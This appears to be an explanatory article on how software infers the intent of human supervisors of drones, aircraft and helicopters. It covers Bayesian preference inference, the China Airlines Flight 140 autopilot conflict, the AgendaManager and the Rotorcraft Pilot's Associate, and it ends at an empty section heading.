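# Inferring What Human Supervisors of Autonomous Vehicles Want

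## What a supervisor's intent is and how a machine can estimate it

Aircraft, drones, boats and cars increasingly do part of their own steering, while the people in charge set goals and limits and occasionally intervene. Engineers call this supervisory control, and the person in charge the supervisor or operator. Supervisors rarely state everything they want, and what they want changes with the situation. Since the 1980s, researchers have therefore built software that estimates the unstated part from what supervisors do and say. The software uses this estimate to pick a route, a height or a target to follow when it has no explicit instruction.

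An operator might supervise four drones that fly themselves between points the operator marks on a map. At take-off, the order is to search a valley for vehicles. Half an hour later, one drone finds a truck. The operator's commander radios that the truck now matters more than the rest of the valley, and that aircraft must stay clear of the northern ridge. The operator sends the nearest drone to circle the truck and turns back to the radio. Nobody has told the other three drones whether to keep searching, whether one of them should leave its sector to replace the circling drone when it runs low on fuel, or how close to the truck is too close. A human wingman would guess, usually correctly. The drones' software needs either more orders, which the operator may not have time to give, or an estimate of what the operator wants.

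### Goal, priorities and limits

The operator's intent is what he or she is trying to bring about at that moment. It includes a goal, priorities and limits, which software has to treat differently. The goal is to keep the truck in view. Priorities determine how to weigh fuel, speed, concealment and coverage of the valley against one another. Limits rule out some actions altogether. The drones may not cross the ridge or drop below a safe height. An armed drone would also be subject to rules of engagement, the orders that require, allow or forbid particular actions, especially the use of force.

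In *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Schneider (2020) worked out these distinctions for drone crews. The mission is the "why". The tasks that make it up are the "what": find the target, confirm its identity, set up a surveillance pattern, keep the target in view, and report. The "how" is the manner of doing those tasks, and experienced operators who have to explain it tend to say that it depends. For the same list of tasks, a crew facing an adversary that can detect aircraft may fly fast to stay manoeuvrable, at a height and distance that show enough of the target in a single pass. Against a weaker adversary, the crew may fly slowly to save fuel, just far enough away that nobody on the ground is likely to see or hear the aircraft.

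Schneider's framework, Operationalized Intent, expresses the "how" in a form software can use, as a ranked list of quality goals and a separate list of execution constraints. A quality goal describes a manner of working, such as maximizing time on station (staying near the target for as long as possible), and the software may sacrifice it for a higher-ranked one. Hard constraints always hold, but the operator may override soft ones, as a pilot must override the minimum safe altitude to land. Schneider uses safety to explain why the lists are separate. "Operate safely" makes a poor quality goal because nobody expects to trade it away and it is too vague to interpret. Schneider splits it into a hard constraint that keeps the aircraft from ever crossing critical thresholds and a quality goal that keeps it inside its normal range unless something more important intervenes.

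If the ranking stayed the same throughout a mission, the operator could enter it once before take-off. To test whether rankings change, Schneider had seven experienced drone operators each fly three simulated missions. The missions began as reconnaissance and turned into support for troops under fire, with interruptions such as a new airspace restriction, a failed generator or a lost data link. The experimenter paused each mission five to seven times so the operator could rank nine quality goals. To compare two rankings, Schneider added up how many places each goal had moved and scaled the sum so that 0 meant identical rankings and 1 meant the greatest possible disagreement. Swapping only the top and bottom goals gives 0.4.

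The largest shift within a mission was significantly above 0.4 across operators and missions, and no operator gave the same ranking twice in a mission. The change from one pause to the next was often small, so priorities seem to have shifted gradually over several events more than suddenly at any single one. The study had only seven operators, working at an unfamiliar control station, so it cannot establish how drone crews in general rank their goals, but it does show that a ranking given at take-off goes out of date.

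*When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) defines intent as "a commitment of a rational agent to bring about a desired outcome" through a course of events that respects both constraints and objectives. The definition follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as partial plans that a person commits to and then keeps updating. On this view, intent includes how events unfold over time as well as the final outcome. For example, if an operator wants a drone to reach a truck unseen, a drone that arrives in plain sight has not fulfilled the operator's intent.

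The definition also distinguishes a change in the operator's priorities from a change in the environment, such as when a route that was stealthy at take-off no longer is. The two look alike to an observer, and both require a new route, but the machine needs a new estimate of the operator's priorities only when those priorities have changed.

### Intent as a commander states it

Armies use commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. It is part of a wider philosophy called mission command, in which orders set the result and leave the execution to subordinates. Australian doctrine summarizes this as "what not how". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Australian version of commander's intent, which also includes the proposed method, and examines how far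 it carries over to machines.

Hepworth and colleagues want autonomous systems to work under the same arrangement. They contrast it with supervision, in which a person directly oversees each system and can intervene in its actions. Supervision needs a continuous data link, which an enemy can disrupt, and it loses much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. A machine under command would act alone within the bounds set by the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement does not fully carry over to machines. Simple tasks are easy to turn into orders, but a broad mission involves implied actions and dependencies, and a machine is more likely to misinterpret the intent and overstep its bounds in more complex settings.

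Telling soldiers "what not how" works partly because they have trained together and can supply the "how" themselves. Software has no such background unless someone provides it, so it must get the "how" from a fuller statement or from an estimate. Researchers disagree about which to use. Schneider reports that Chris Miller favours a fuller statement, arguing that inferring intent and acting on it automatically is prone to error. In Miller's view, operators do better with a vocabulary of "plays", which are named plans that a person can call quickly and explicitly, as a sports team does. Schneider accepts this for the "what" but not entirely for the "how", since a play called at a high level still leaves speed, height and distance open.

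Much of the dispute is about how to weigh the operator's time against the risk of a wrong action. Every statement takes some of the operator's time, which is scarcest when the situation is changing fastest. A wrong estimate takes no time at first, but it can lead to a wrong action that the operator notices late. Schneider's design is a compromise: the software estimates the ranking, and the operator can see and overrule it.

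### Tasks and weights

One of two basic ways for software to represent intent is as a choice among known tasks. In this approach, called plan recognition, designers list the aims an operator might plausibly have, such as finding new targets, tracking known targets or returning to base, and the software works out which one best explains the actions it has observed. Plan recognition suits trained crews who follow established procedures, and its result is easy to show to an operator. However, it can't identify an aim that the designers left off the list, even when the operator's actions clearly point to it.

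The other way is an objective function, the formula by which a planner scores possible plans. Usually it is a weighted sum of measured quantities, which engineers call features. For a drone that should arrive both soon and unseen, it might be:

cost = w₁ × (minutes of flight) + w₂ × (minutes in the enemy's view)

The planner picks the route with the lowest cost. The numbers w₁ and w₂, called feature weights, determine how much each quantity counts. Suppose route A takes 10 minutes, 4 of them in view, and route B takes 14 minutes, 1 of them in view. With both weights at 1, A costs 14 and B costs 15, so the drone takes A. With w₂ raised to 3, A costs 22 and B costs 17, so the drone takes B. Preference inference means estimating these weights from evidence about the person.

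Shaikh and Goodrich let the operator set the weights directly. Their interface displays several candidate routes and lets the operator mix three adverbs, "quickly", "stealthily" and "efficiently", as if mixing colours. The software continually recalculates the current route's distance, exposure and fuel use. If an enemy approaches and the route's mixture drifts too far from the one the operator chose, the software displays an alternative and the operator decides whether to switch. The paper reports only in-house simulations, so there is no evidence yet that the software's threshold matches the point at which people feel a route no longer does what they asked.

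Unlike a list of tasks, weights can express compromises that no designer named in advance, but they handle limits badly. Even if flying over the ridge carries a very large penalty, a planner will still choose that route if every alternative has a larger total penalty. This is a good reason to keep constraints out of the weighted sum, as Schneider does.

### From one command to a probability

An operator's command is evidence because a person who wanted something else would probably have given a different one. To use it, software needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is the noisy-choice model, in which people tend to pick the better option but sometimes miss it, and miss it less often when the difference is large. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified:

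P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, and r(c) is its value under a candidate goal, or set of weights. The sum runs over every option c′ available to the person. The number β expresses how reliably people choose well. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, so the choice gives no information about the goal. At a very high β, the person almost always takes the best option. Psychologists and economists use the same model. Jeon and colleagues also derive it by assuming that a person settles for an option that is, on average, close enough to the best.

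The noisy-choice model runs from a supposed goal to the probability of a command. The software needs to go the other way, and Bayes' rule does that:

P(goal | command) = P(command | goal) × P(goal) / P(command)

P(goal) is the probability the software assigned to the goal before the command arrived. Suppose the operator with four drones has only two possible goals, "find new targets" and "track known targets". With no other information, the software assigns each a probability of 0.5. The operator then orders a drone to search a new area. Suppose this command has probability 0.6 if the operator wants to find new targets and 0.2 if the operator wants to track known ones. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for finding and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for tracking. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the software divides each result by their total, 0.40, and "find new targets" rises to 0.75. If the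 operator orders another search, the software starts with 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying now gives 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing by their total raises "find new targets" to 0.90.

The result depends heavily on β. If the operator's only alternative was some other kind of command, doubling β would change 0.6 and 0.2 to about 0.69 and 0.06, and the same single search command would raise the probability of the first goal to 0.92. A designer who overestimates how consistent operators are will therefore build software that assigns too much probability to the goal it infers.

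The calculation also assumes that the goal stays fixed. Suppose that after the two search commands the operator switches to tracking and gives only other commands, which have probability 0.4 under "find new targets" and 0.8 under "track known targets". The estimated probability of "find new targets" falls from 0.90 to 0.82, 0.69 and 0.53, and drops below one half only at the fourth command. After ten search commands, it would take sixteen other commands to do the same. The more evidence the software has accumulated for the old goal, the longer it takes to detect a new one. Methods such as hidden Markov models address this by allowing the goal to change between observations.

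The same rule works for weights, with each possible set of weights replacing a goal. When the evidence is observed behaviour, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a given objective function, while the inverse version infers an objective function that would explain the observed behaviour. The software treats a route that somebody flew as a choice among all the routes that person could have flown. There are usually far too many possible routes to sum over, so practical systems approximate the sum. Many also compute only the single best-fitting set of weights, which discards information about how many other sets would have fitted nearly as well.

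### Why the estimate can go wrong

The same action is often consistent with several aims. An operator who sends a drone along the valley road may be searching for new vehicles or checking where the known truck is heading. More commands usually make the aim clearer, but in a fast mission the software may have to act on the first.

A single choice also leaves the operator's weights uncertain. An operator who picks route B over route A, accepting 4 extra minutes of flight to save 3 minutes in view, shows only that they weight a minute in view more than 1⅓ times as heavily as a minute of flight. The ratio could be 2 or 200. If the planner then finds an hour's detour that saves one minute in view, the drone will ignore it at a ratio of 2 but take it at 200. Jeon and colleagues explain that when the objective is a weighted sum, a comparison between two routes cuts the space of possible weights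 in half and rules out only one side. The comparison also can't show how much a feature matters if both routes share it. In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it, and both available routes reach the destination. Picking the route around the rug tells the robot about the person's preference regarding the rug, but not how much they care about it arriving.

People also make mistakes, and the noisy-choice model covers only some of them. It allows for an operator who sees all the options and picks a slightly worse one, but not for an operator who never noticed the better route or whose screen did not display it. In those cases, the software will wrongly conclude that the operator prefers the worse route. Jeon and colleagues point out that whenever the set of options is implicit, the designer has to assume what it was, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong inference.

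Intent is hardest to estimate when the software has no measurement of what the person cares about. Schneider tried to estimate the drone operators' rankings with a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. It learned from 16 of the 21 recorded missions, using 113 measurements of the aircraft, the weather, the map and the operator's use of the controls. During one of the five test missions, the aircraft lost its data link. The operator's ranking moved away from the estimate, but the estimate did not change with it because the measurements did not include the status of the link. Adding measurements would not have fixed every error, since the estimator also failed to respond to the generator failure, which the data did record.

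At the moments when operators gave their rankings, the typical estimate was 0.40 to 0.45 away from the truth on Schneider's scale, roughly as far as if the top and bottom goals had been swapped. Operators also disagreed with each other. In the same situation, two of them had about an even chance of differing by at least 0.4. *Estimating Operationalized Intent using Random Forests* (Schneider, Engle and Miller, 2022) reports that the estimator was more accurate than a baseline drawn from this variation, and that it improved when it received the operator's identity and explicit input. The software could therefore do about as well as a colleague's ranking, but because colleagues disagree this much, that is little justification for acting without asking the operator.

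### Watching, asking, correction and speech

The software can get evidence of an operator's intent in four ways. It can record the operator's actions, such as commands, routes and marks on a map. It can query the operator, for instance by presenting two plans to choose between or several to rank. The operator can correct the software by dragging a route or taking hold of the steering wheel. The operator can also state their intent in speech, in text or through a setting.

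Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices, so one Bayesian calculation can combine them. For each kind of evidence, the designer specifies what options the person had and what vehicle behaviour each option stands for. When the person is asked to choose between two plans, the options and the behaviours they stand for are obvious. For a correction, the options are all the changes the person could have made, and the software extends a nudge at one point into a smooth change along the whole route. For a sentence such as "Do not go over the water", the software considers the routes that fit the sentence. Even switching a robot off is a choice, since the person could have let it continue, and it implies that the person preferred stopping to whatever the robot was about to do.

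The four methods differ in how much they demand of the operator and in what they leave uncertain. Watching takes none of the operator's time, but silence is hard to interpret. A person who ignores a feature while demonstrating a task may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on something else, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) argues that demonstrations alone cannot settle which. The paper's method finds the features that the demonstrations left undetermined and asks the person about them in ordinary language. The person then gives further demonstrations with those features in mind. In a user study with a physical robot, this produced estimates closer to what people wanted than the alternatives did, though the responses suggested that no one form of feedback suits everybody.

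Language is quick and can name exactly what matters, but *Masked IRL* (2025) treats it as too ambiguous to convey what someone wants on its own, and combines it with demonstrations so that each clarifies the other. An operator who types "keep your distance from the truck" has identified the relevant feature but not how far away to stay. If the operator then flies one drone past the truck at 400 metres, the software has a rough figure for that distance.

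## China Airlines Flight 140: an autopilot and a crew with opposite goals

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, crashed beside the runway at Nagoya, Japan, on the evening of 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The first officer was trying to land while the autopilot was set to climb, and for about half a minute they moved different parts of the tail in opposite directions. The autopilot could not estimate what the crew wanted. It used the selected mode in place of the crew's goal and stayed in that mode, although nearly everything the crew did suggested they wanted a different one.

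### The last hundred seconds

Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), reconstructed the approach from the flight data and cockpit voice recorders. The first officer had switched off both autopilots and was flying by hand down the glide path, the radio beam that leads to the runway. At about 1,070 feet he triggered the go lever, which commands a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing, adds thrust and climbs away. The Commission concluded that he triggered it by accident. The go lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a hand gripping the knob or pulling back the thrust moves in the direction that triggers it.

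The captain noticed within seconds and told him to "disengage it". By then the extra thrust had carried the aircraft above the glide path, so the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to get back down. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots (the Commission could not establish which) engaged both autopilots, probably hoping they would bring the aircraft back to the glide path. Go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots engaged in that mode.

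Pilots raise and lower an airliner's nose with the elevators, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, or stabiliser. On the A300 the whole stabiliser also tilts, so that pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control wheel. The first officer's push held the elevators nose-down. The autopilots could not move them back, but they could still tilt the stabiliser nose-up. The stabiliser, including the elevators, has about three times the area of the elevators alone, so each degree of its movement had much more effect. For the first few seconds the two effects roughly cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and then began to descend, which hid how far the stabiliser had moved.

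| Local time | Crew | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer triggers the go lever | Go-around mode engages and thrust rises |
| 20:14:18 | One pilot engages both autopilots; first officer keeps pushing the wheel | Stabiliser starts moving from 5.3° nose-up |
| 20:14:37 | First officer is still pushing | Stabiliser reaches 12.3°, close to its limit |
| 20:14:49 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | Stabiliser stays at 12.3° |
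| 20:14:57 | Crew continues the approach | Stall protection adds thrust and the nose rises |
| 20:15:03 | Captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward | Aircraft stops descending and starts to climb |
| 20:15:11 | Captain gives up the landing and adds full thrust | Nose rises steeply and speed falls |
| 20:15:31 | Crew tries to regain control | Stalled aircraft peaks at about 1,730 feet and dives |
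| 20:15:45 | | Aircraft hits the ground |

Disconnecting the autopilots stopped them from trimming any further but left the stabiliser where they had moved it. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," the first officer reported two seconds later. The stall protection then added thrust automatically because the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. With the stabiliser at this setting, the extra thrust pushed the nose up to 18 degrees. The captain finally decided to go around, 66 seconds after the lever had commanded a go-around. By then, full thrust drove the nose past 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled.

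### A command the crew could not take back

The noisy-choice model allows for mistaken commands, but the A300's autopilot did not. It treated the go lever as proof that the crew wanted to climb and ignored everything they did afterwards. The first officer pushed on the wheel for half a minute and reduced the thrust. He also seems to have pressed the switch that adjusts the stabiliser three times, but that switch does not work while an autopilot is engaged.

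The effect of pushing on the control wheel depended on the autopilot's mode. In most modes, a force of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot. While the autopilot was capturing the glide path, a lighter push steered the aircraft, and the autopilot resumed when the pilot let go. In go-around mode and the last stage of an automatic landing, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot stayed on and kept tilting the stabiliser. Airbus had provided this override for overcoming a faulty autopilot, and its manual cautioned pilots against using it on one that was working properly. The Commission thought the captain might have expected the override to work because of his experience with the Boeing 747 or because of the A300's own glide-path function.

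The crew probably also tried to state their goal. The Commission inferred that one of them pressed the button for land mode, which on this aircraft could not cancel a go-around. The crew first had to select other modes for both vertical and sideways guidance. If so, they stated the correct goal and the machine did not accept it, which is a problem for the view that supervisors should state their intent and machines should not guess it. Stating intent only works if the supervisor can see whether the machine has accepted the instruction, and the captain was still asking about land mode about 50 seconds after he noticed the mistake.

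The Commission listed twelve contributing factors, some involving people and others design. The pilots did not understand the automatic flight system well enough and coordinated poorly, and the captain took over too late. The lever was easy to trigger by accident, the manual was unclear, and the aircraft accepted two control inputs with different objectives without alerting anyone. An early version of the A300-600 had sounded a warning whenever the stabiliser moved, even under autopilot. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce the excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus silenced the warning whenever an autopilot was in command.

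Airbus had already issued a modification in June 1993 that disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode, above 400 feet, when a pilot pushed or pulled the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force. The Commission believed that this would have kept Flight 140 out of danger. Airbus had classed the change as "Recommended", although three similar incidents had occurred since 1985. China Airlines decided to install it when the aircraft's flight control computers next needed repair, but they needed no repair before the accident. French regulators made the change mandatory in August 1994.

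France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, supported the automatic disconnection but disputed much of the rest of the Commission's report, in comments printed with it. The BEA argued that Airbus had given operators ample warning, that the first officer had practised this override in a simulator in 1992, and that any pilot should disconnect an autopilot that behaves unexpectedly. It also opposed adding another alarm, arguing that too many alarms make flying less safe. The first officer did disconnect the autopilots, but not until twelve seconds after the stabiliser had reached its furthest point.

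### Three kinds of misreading

In the three earlier incidents, a pilot had also pushed against an engaged autopilot while it tilted the stabiliser the other way. The mechanics were nearly the same each time, but the crews wanted different things. Together with Flight 140, the incidents show three ways a machine can be wrong about what its supervisor wants, whether it estimates that intent or only stores it.

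A machine can pursue a goal that its supervisor never had. Flight 140's crew did not want to go around when the lever moved. In 1989, the captain of an A300 approaching Helsinki also hit the go levers by accident, and he recovered after the nose had risen to 35.5 degrees.

An autopilot can also pursue an outdated goal. In 1985 an A300-600 descending under autopilot reached the altitude its crew had selected, 4,200 feet, and the autopilot levelled off to hold it. The crew, who evidently believed the autopilot was off, pushed the wheel to keep descending. The selected altitude had presumably been right when they entered it, but they now wanted to be lower.

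Finally, a machine can have the right goal and pursue it past a limit. In Moscow in 1991, controllers told an Airbus A310 to go around, and the crew selected go-around mode on purpose. The aircraft was light and climbed more steeply than the pilot liked, so he pushed the wheel to soften the climb. The stabiliser moved against him, the nose reached 88 degrees, and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled and dived repeatedly before the crew regained control. Pilot and autopilot both wanted to go around, and disagreed only about how steeply. (Rules-of-engagement violations in a later drone experiment belong to the same kind.)

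Each kind needs a different remedy. Software can catch a wrong goal by checking a command, when it arrives, against the other available evidence. It can catch an out-of-date goal only if it keeps checking afterwards. Neither check would have helped in Moscow, because the selected mode matched the crew's goal. The machine there needed a limit that it could not exceed to reach the goal, like Schneider's hard constraints.

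### Would an estimate of intent have helped?

At Nagoya, plenty of evidence indicated that the crew wanted to land. The control tower had cleared them to land 26 seconds before the lever moved. The wheels were down, the flaps were set for landing and the runway was in sight. After the lever moved, the first officer pushed the nose down and reduced thrust, the opposite of what a pilot does to go around. Software that compared this evidence with the selected mode could have detected a mismatch before the stabiliser had moved far.

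But the lever was evidence too, and strong evidence, because pilots seldom trigger it by accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of go-lever activations are deliberate. Suppose also that pilots push hard against the climb after 5% of deliberate activations and 90% of accidental ones. When the software detects a hard push, Bayes' rule gives:

P(accident | push) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

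A push that is eighteen times as likely when the crew has engaged go-around mode by accident therefore raises the probability of an accidental engagement only to about one half. That easily justifies a warning, but not switching to a landing, because a crew that intends to go around may be climbing away from an obstacle on the runway. The Moscow pilot's push would have looked much like the one at Nagoya, and software that treated it as a wish to land would have been wrong.

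Speech might have settled the question, but software in the cockpit would have had only seconds to interpret it, and investigators with months to study the recording disagreed about what the captain meant by "disengage it". The Commission thought he most likely meant go-around mode. The BEA thought he could equally have meant the automatic throttle, since fourteen seconds later he told the first officer to "disengage that throttle".

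Automation can also create a conflict by replacing a mode that the crew selected. In September 1994 the crew of an A310 approaching Orly airport, near Paris, let the speed rise 2 knots above the limit for the flaps. By design, the automation switched from the descent mode they had selected to one that aimed for the selected altitude. The crew had set that altitude to 4,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the engines began to speed up. The crew did not notice the mode change. The aircraft pitched up to 59 degrees and stalled, and the crew recovered at 830 feet. The mode change began the sequence, but French investigators attributed the upset itself to the pilot, who had trimmed the stabiliser nose-up by hand while pushing the wheel forward. Still, the automation had changed its goal for a sensible reason, and the crew unknowingly worked against the new one.

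The 1993 modification avoided most of these difficulties because it did not depend on what the pilot wanted. A hard push shows that the pilot and autopilot disagree, and handing over control is a reasonable response whether the pilot wants to land or to climb more gently. It would have suited both Nagoya and Moscow. It still relied on a threshold, which could be set too high or too low. One benefit Airbus listed for the same package of changes was fewer unwanted disconnections when a pilot merely takes firm hold of the column. The new rule did not apply below 400 feet, so the old conflict could still occur there.

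### The AgendaManager

Software can also leave the selected mode alone and tell the crew that the mode's goal differs from theirs. In the 1990s Ken Funk and colleagues at Oregon State University built an experimental program, the AgendaManager, to do this. Cha and Funk (1997), in *Communicating pilot goals to an intelligent cockpit aiding system*, justified the need for it by citing several recent accidents in which people and machines had conflicting goals. Funk had earlier studied pilots who attended to the wrong task at the wrong time, an error the group found in 76 of 324 accident reports. The group extended this work to goals because autopilots and flight computers were by then doing part of the flying.

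*The AgendaManager* (Funk and Braune, 1999) defines a goal as a representation of a person's or machine's intent to change the aircraft's state or maintain it. "Descend to 9,000 feet" is a goal whether it is in a pilot's mind or an autopilot's settings. The program described in the paper kept a list of these goals. Small software modules called agents monitored the pilot, the automatic flight system and equipment such as the engines and fuel tanks, and added each goal they detected to the list.

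The automatic flight system's goals came from its settings. Cha and Funk developed a method meant to recognise the pilot's goals, both explicit and implicit. In the version that Funk and Braune tested, a speech recogniser picked out altitude, speed and heading goals as pilots repeated air traffic control's instructions aloud. Pilots do this anyway, so declaring a goal took no extra time. The program assumed other goals based on the state of the aircraft. If the fuel tanks were out of balance, for example, it added the goal of correcting them, since any pilot would want to.

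The AgendaManager then compared the goals in pairs. In one of Funk and Braune's examples, a controller clears the aircraft to 9,000 feet. The pilot repeats the figure correctly but sets the autopilot to 8,000. The aircraft is descending, as it should be, so its movement won't reveal the mistake until it passes 9,000 feet. The AgendaManager can display an amber message straight away because it has both numbers. It did not correct the setting, because its designers wanted it to act as a memory aid and leave the pilot in control. Several later cockpit assistants also showed the crew their conclusions.

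Ten airline pilots took part in the evaluation, but the first two only helped refine the set-up. Each pilot flew two half-hour scenarios in a simple simulator, one with the AgendaManager and one with a conventional alerting system that had no information about the pilot's goals. The experimenters introduced equipment faults and goal conflicts during the flights.

| Measure | AgendaManager | Conventional system | p-value |
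|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflicts corrected | 100% | 70% | 0.057 |
| Average time to resolve a conflict | 34.7 s | 53.6 s | 0.082 |
| Correct priority between flying and equipment faults | 72% | 46% | 0.031 |
| Time with every function satisfactory | 65% | 52% | 0.025 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The AgendaManager met that standard for helping pilots put flying ahead of equipment faults. It narrowly missed it on both measures of goal conflict, although Funk and Braune at one point call the difference in conflicts corrected significant. Pilots took about 19.5 seconds to fix equipment faults with either system, so the AgendaManager did not make them faster at everything.

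The results also make the program look somewhat better than it was. Even after forty minutes of training on each voice, the recogniser missed 5% to 10% of the pilots' spoken goals, and the experimenter entered those by hand. Otherwise, the program would have had no goal to compare with the autopilot's setting in those cases. The simulator was also built for one pilot, but all the participants normally flew in crews of two.

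On Flight 140, a version of the AgendaManager that could process landing clearances could have flagged the conflict as soon as the lever moved, but it is less clear that this would have saved the aircraft. The captain told the first officer that he had triggered the go lever, and twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode, so a message about the mode would have repeated what the captain already knew. He seems not to have known that the stabiliser was moving, or how to leave the mode. There was also very little time, since the stabiliser took about 18 seconds to reach its furthest point and pilots using the AgendaManager took 34.7 seconds on average to resolve a conflict. Those were different conflicts in a simple simulator, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to prefer a warning about the stabiliser itself, or an autopilot that disconnects when the pilot pushes hard.

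## Helicopter assistants that recognise what the crew is trying to do

The AgendaManager worked with goals that pilots already spoke aloud, such as an altitude or a heading. Crews of military scout helicopters don't habitually announce their goals. When they come under fire, the pilots turn away, look for the source and call for help, and they are unlikely to tell a computer that they have switched from navigating to evading. In the 1990s the US Army funded an assistant that would infer such changes from the crew's actions.

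The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was a five-year, $80 million research programme for a future attack and scout helicopter. Miller and Hannen (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, describe it as the Army's largest research and development commitment of the time. They define an "associate" as a set of programs that together behave like a capable human colleague. It covers roughly the same range of work as a person and usually follows the pilots' lead, but takes the initiative when necessary. Helicopter missions suited the idea because the Army had planned its procedures in detail and trained its pilots heavily in them.

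### Running a model of the pilot backwards

The Army programme extended the Pilot's Associate, an assistant for fighter pilots that the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were developing in the 1980s. In *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*, Merkel (1987) was already considering how the technology might be used in helicopters.

Fighter pilots have little time to tell a computer what they want. McCoy and Boys, in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, wanted pilots to be able to order a task without specifying exactly how to do it. In their design, pilots could give simple commands, or complex ones that the software would break down into steps. The software would infer the rest of the pilots' intent from their behaviour and the situation.

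McCoy and Boys proposed inferring the pilot's purpose with a tool that aircraft designers already used, a simulated pilot that predicts how hard a real one will have to work. The simulation starts with a situation and derives the demands it makes on the pilot, then a plan for meeting them, and finally the actions. After take-off, for example, one demand is to retract the landing gear. McCoy and Boys wanted to run this model in reverse during the flight. The software would detect an action, find the procedure it belonged to and infer the pilot's purpose, then work back to the demands and situation that must have prompted it. It would use input from the stick and throttle, the touch panel, the helmet sight, the pilot's voice and perhaps eye movements.

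This scheme relies heavily on context. In one of their examples, a pilot opens the "Systems" menu, which shows only that the pilot wants information about the aircraft's systems. But if there have also been signs of engine trouble that the pilot would have noticed, the software can conclude that the pilot wants the detailed engine display.

An action that does not fit the expected procedure is much harder to interpret. McCoy and Boys list several explanations. The software may be wrong about the pilot's goal, or the pilot may have skipped a step, be missing critical information, or have started a second procedure while continuing with the first. The right response depends on which explanation is true, because software that always assumes a change of goal will never catch a forgotten step, and software that always assumes a mistake will keep correcting a pilot who has changed the plan on purpose.

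### Tasks, triggers and templates

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate represented what the crew might be doing as a task network, which held every task a crew could perform in the aircraft and alternative ways of performing it. Preparation for each flight included building a version that matched the mission plan. Each task had conditions for starting and finishing, which either a pilot's action or an outside event could meet. The software could therefore track which tasks were active, finished or still to come.

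One of these tasks was "actions on contact", the Army's procedure for meeting an enemy unexpectedly. It became active automatically when the helicopter's sensors detected an unexpected threat. But sensors make mistakes, and no sensor of the time could detect rifle fire, so the crew might be responding to an attack while the software still treated them as following the planned route.

A component called the Crew Intent Estimator covered this gap. It compared the pilots' recent actions with stored templates of the actions that typically make up a task. Evasive manoeuvres, swinging the weapons round and certain radio calls together matched the template for actions on contact, so the estimator could add that task to the active list even though no sensor had reported anything. Each of those actions alone could have another explanation, since a pilot may turn sharply to avoid a power line or swing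 a weapon round to check that it moves.

The estimator also compared the crew's actions with the mission plan to determine whether the pilots were still following it or had switched to another goal. If they had switched, it revised the task network. The other parts of the associate took their list of active tasks from that network, so a single inference could change what every cockpit display showed.

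Templates are quick to check, and a designer can read them to see why the software reached a conclusion. However, somebody has to write each one in advance, and a crew that improvises will match none of them or the wrong one. The approach is still in use, and *Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model* (2025) describes a model that also recognises intent from sequences of cockpit operations. Other cockpit researchers have used hidden Markov models, which learn from recorded flights how hidden intentions follow one another.

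### Two minutes with an unexpected threat

The associate's Cockpit Information Manager turned the task list into displays. When the list changed, it worked out who should do each task (pilot, copilot or automation), what information the task needed and where to show it. It scored each possible arrangement partly on how much work it would give the crew and how far it departed from what pilots expected to see. If there was time, it looked for a better arrangement before sending one to the cockpit, but the crew usually saw no change.

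Miller and Hannen illustrate the process with a scenario of about two minutes in which a crew on a reconnaissance mission encounters an enemy.

| What happens | Active task | What changes in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Crew flies towards the area it has to scout | Ingress | Map covers a wide area and shows routes and passage points |
| An unexpected threat appears | Actions on contact: manoeuvre to avoid detection, scan with sensors, send a report | Displays show sensor, map and flight pages; map zooms in and threat symbols replace most navigation symbols |
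| Crew decides to fight | Attack: choose a position, choose weapons, engage, assess the damage | Weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page; pop-up windows move to keep threats visible |
| Crew leaves | Egress | Map returns to a wide view with navigation symbols |

Sensors can trigger the second step, but the third depends on the crew. The estimator has to determine whether the pilots intend to fight, since they could equally well report the threat and slip past it. Once "attack" is active, the associate recommends a combat position and explains it in a window with scores on nine criteria. The window is large and could cover the vehicles the crew is about to attack if its position were fixed, so the software places it where it hides as little as possible.

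A wrong estimate here has limited consequences. If the software wrongly infers that the crew is evading a threat, it removes navigation symbols the pilots were using, and they have to bring them back. That is a nuisance, and could be more serious at low level in bad weather, but it does not change the helicopter's course, whereas on Flight 140 the autopilot moved the stabiliser to pursue its goal.

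### Four buttons that show the estimate

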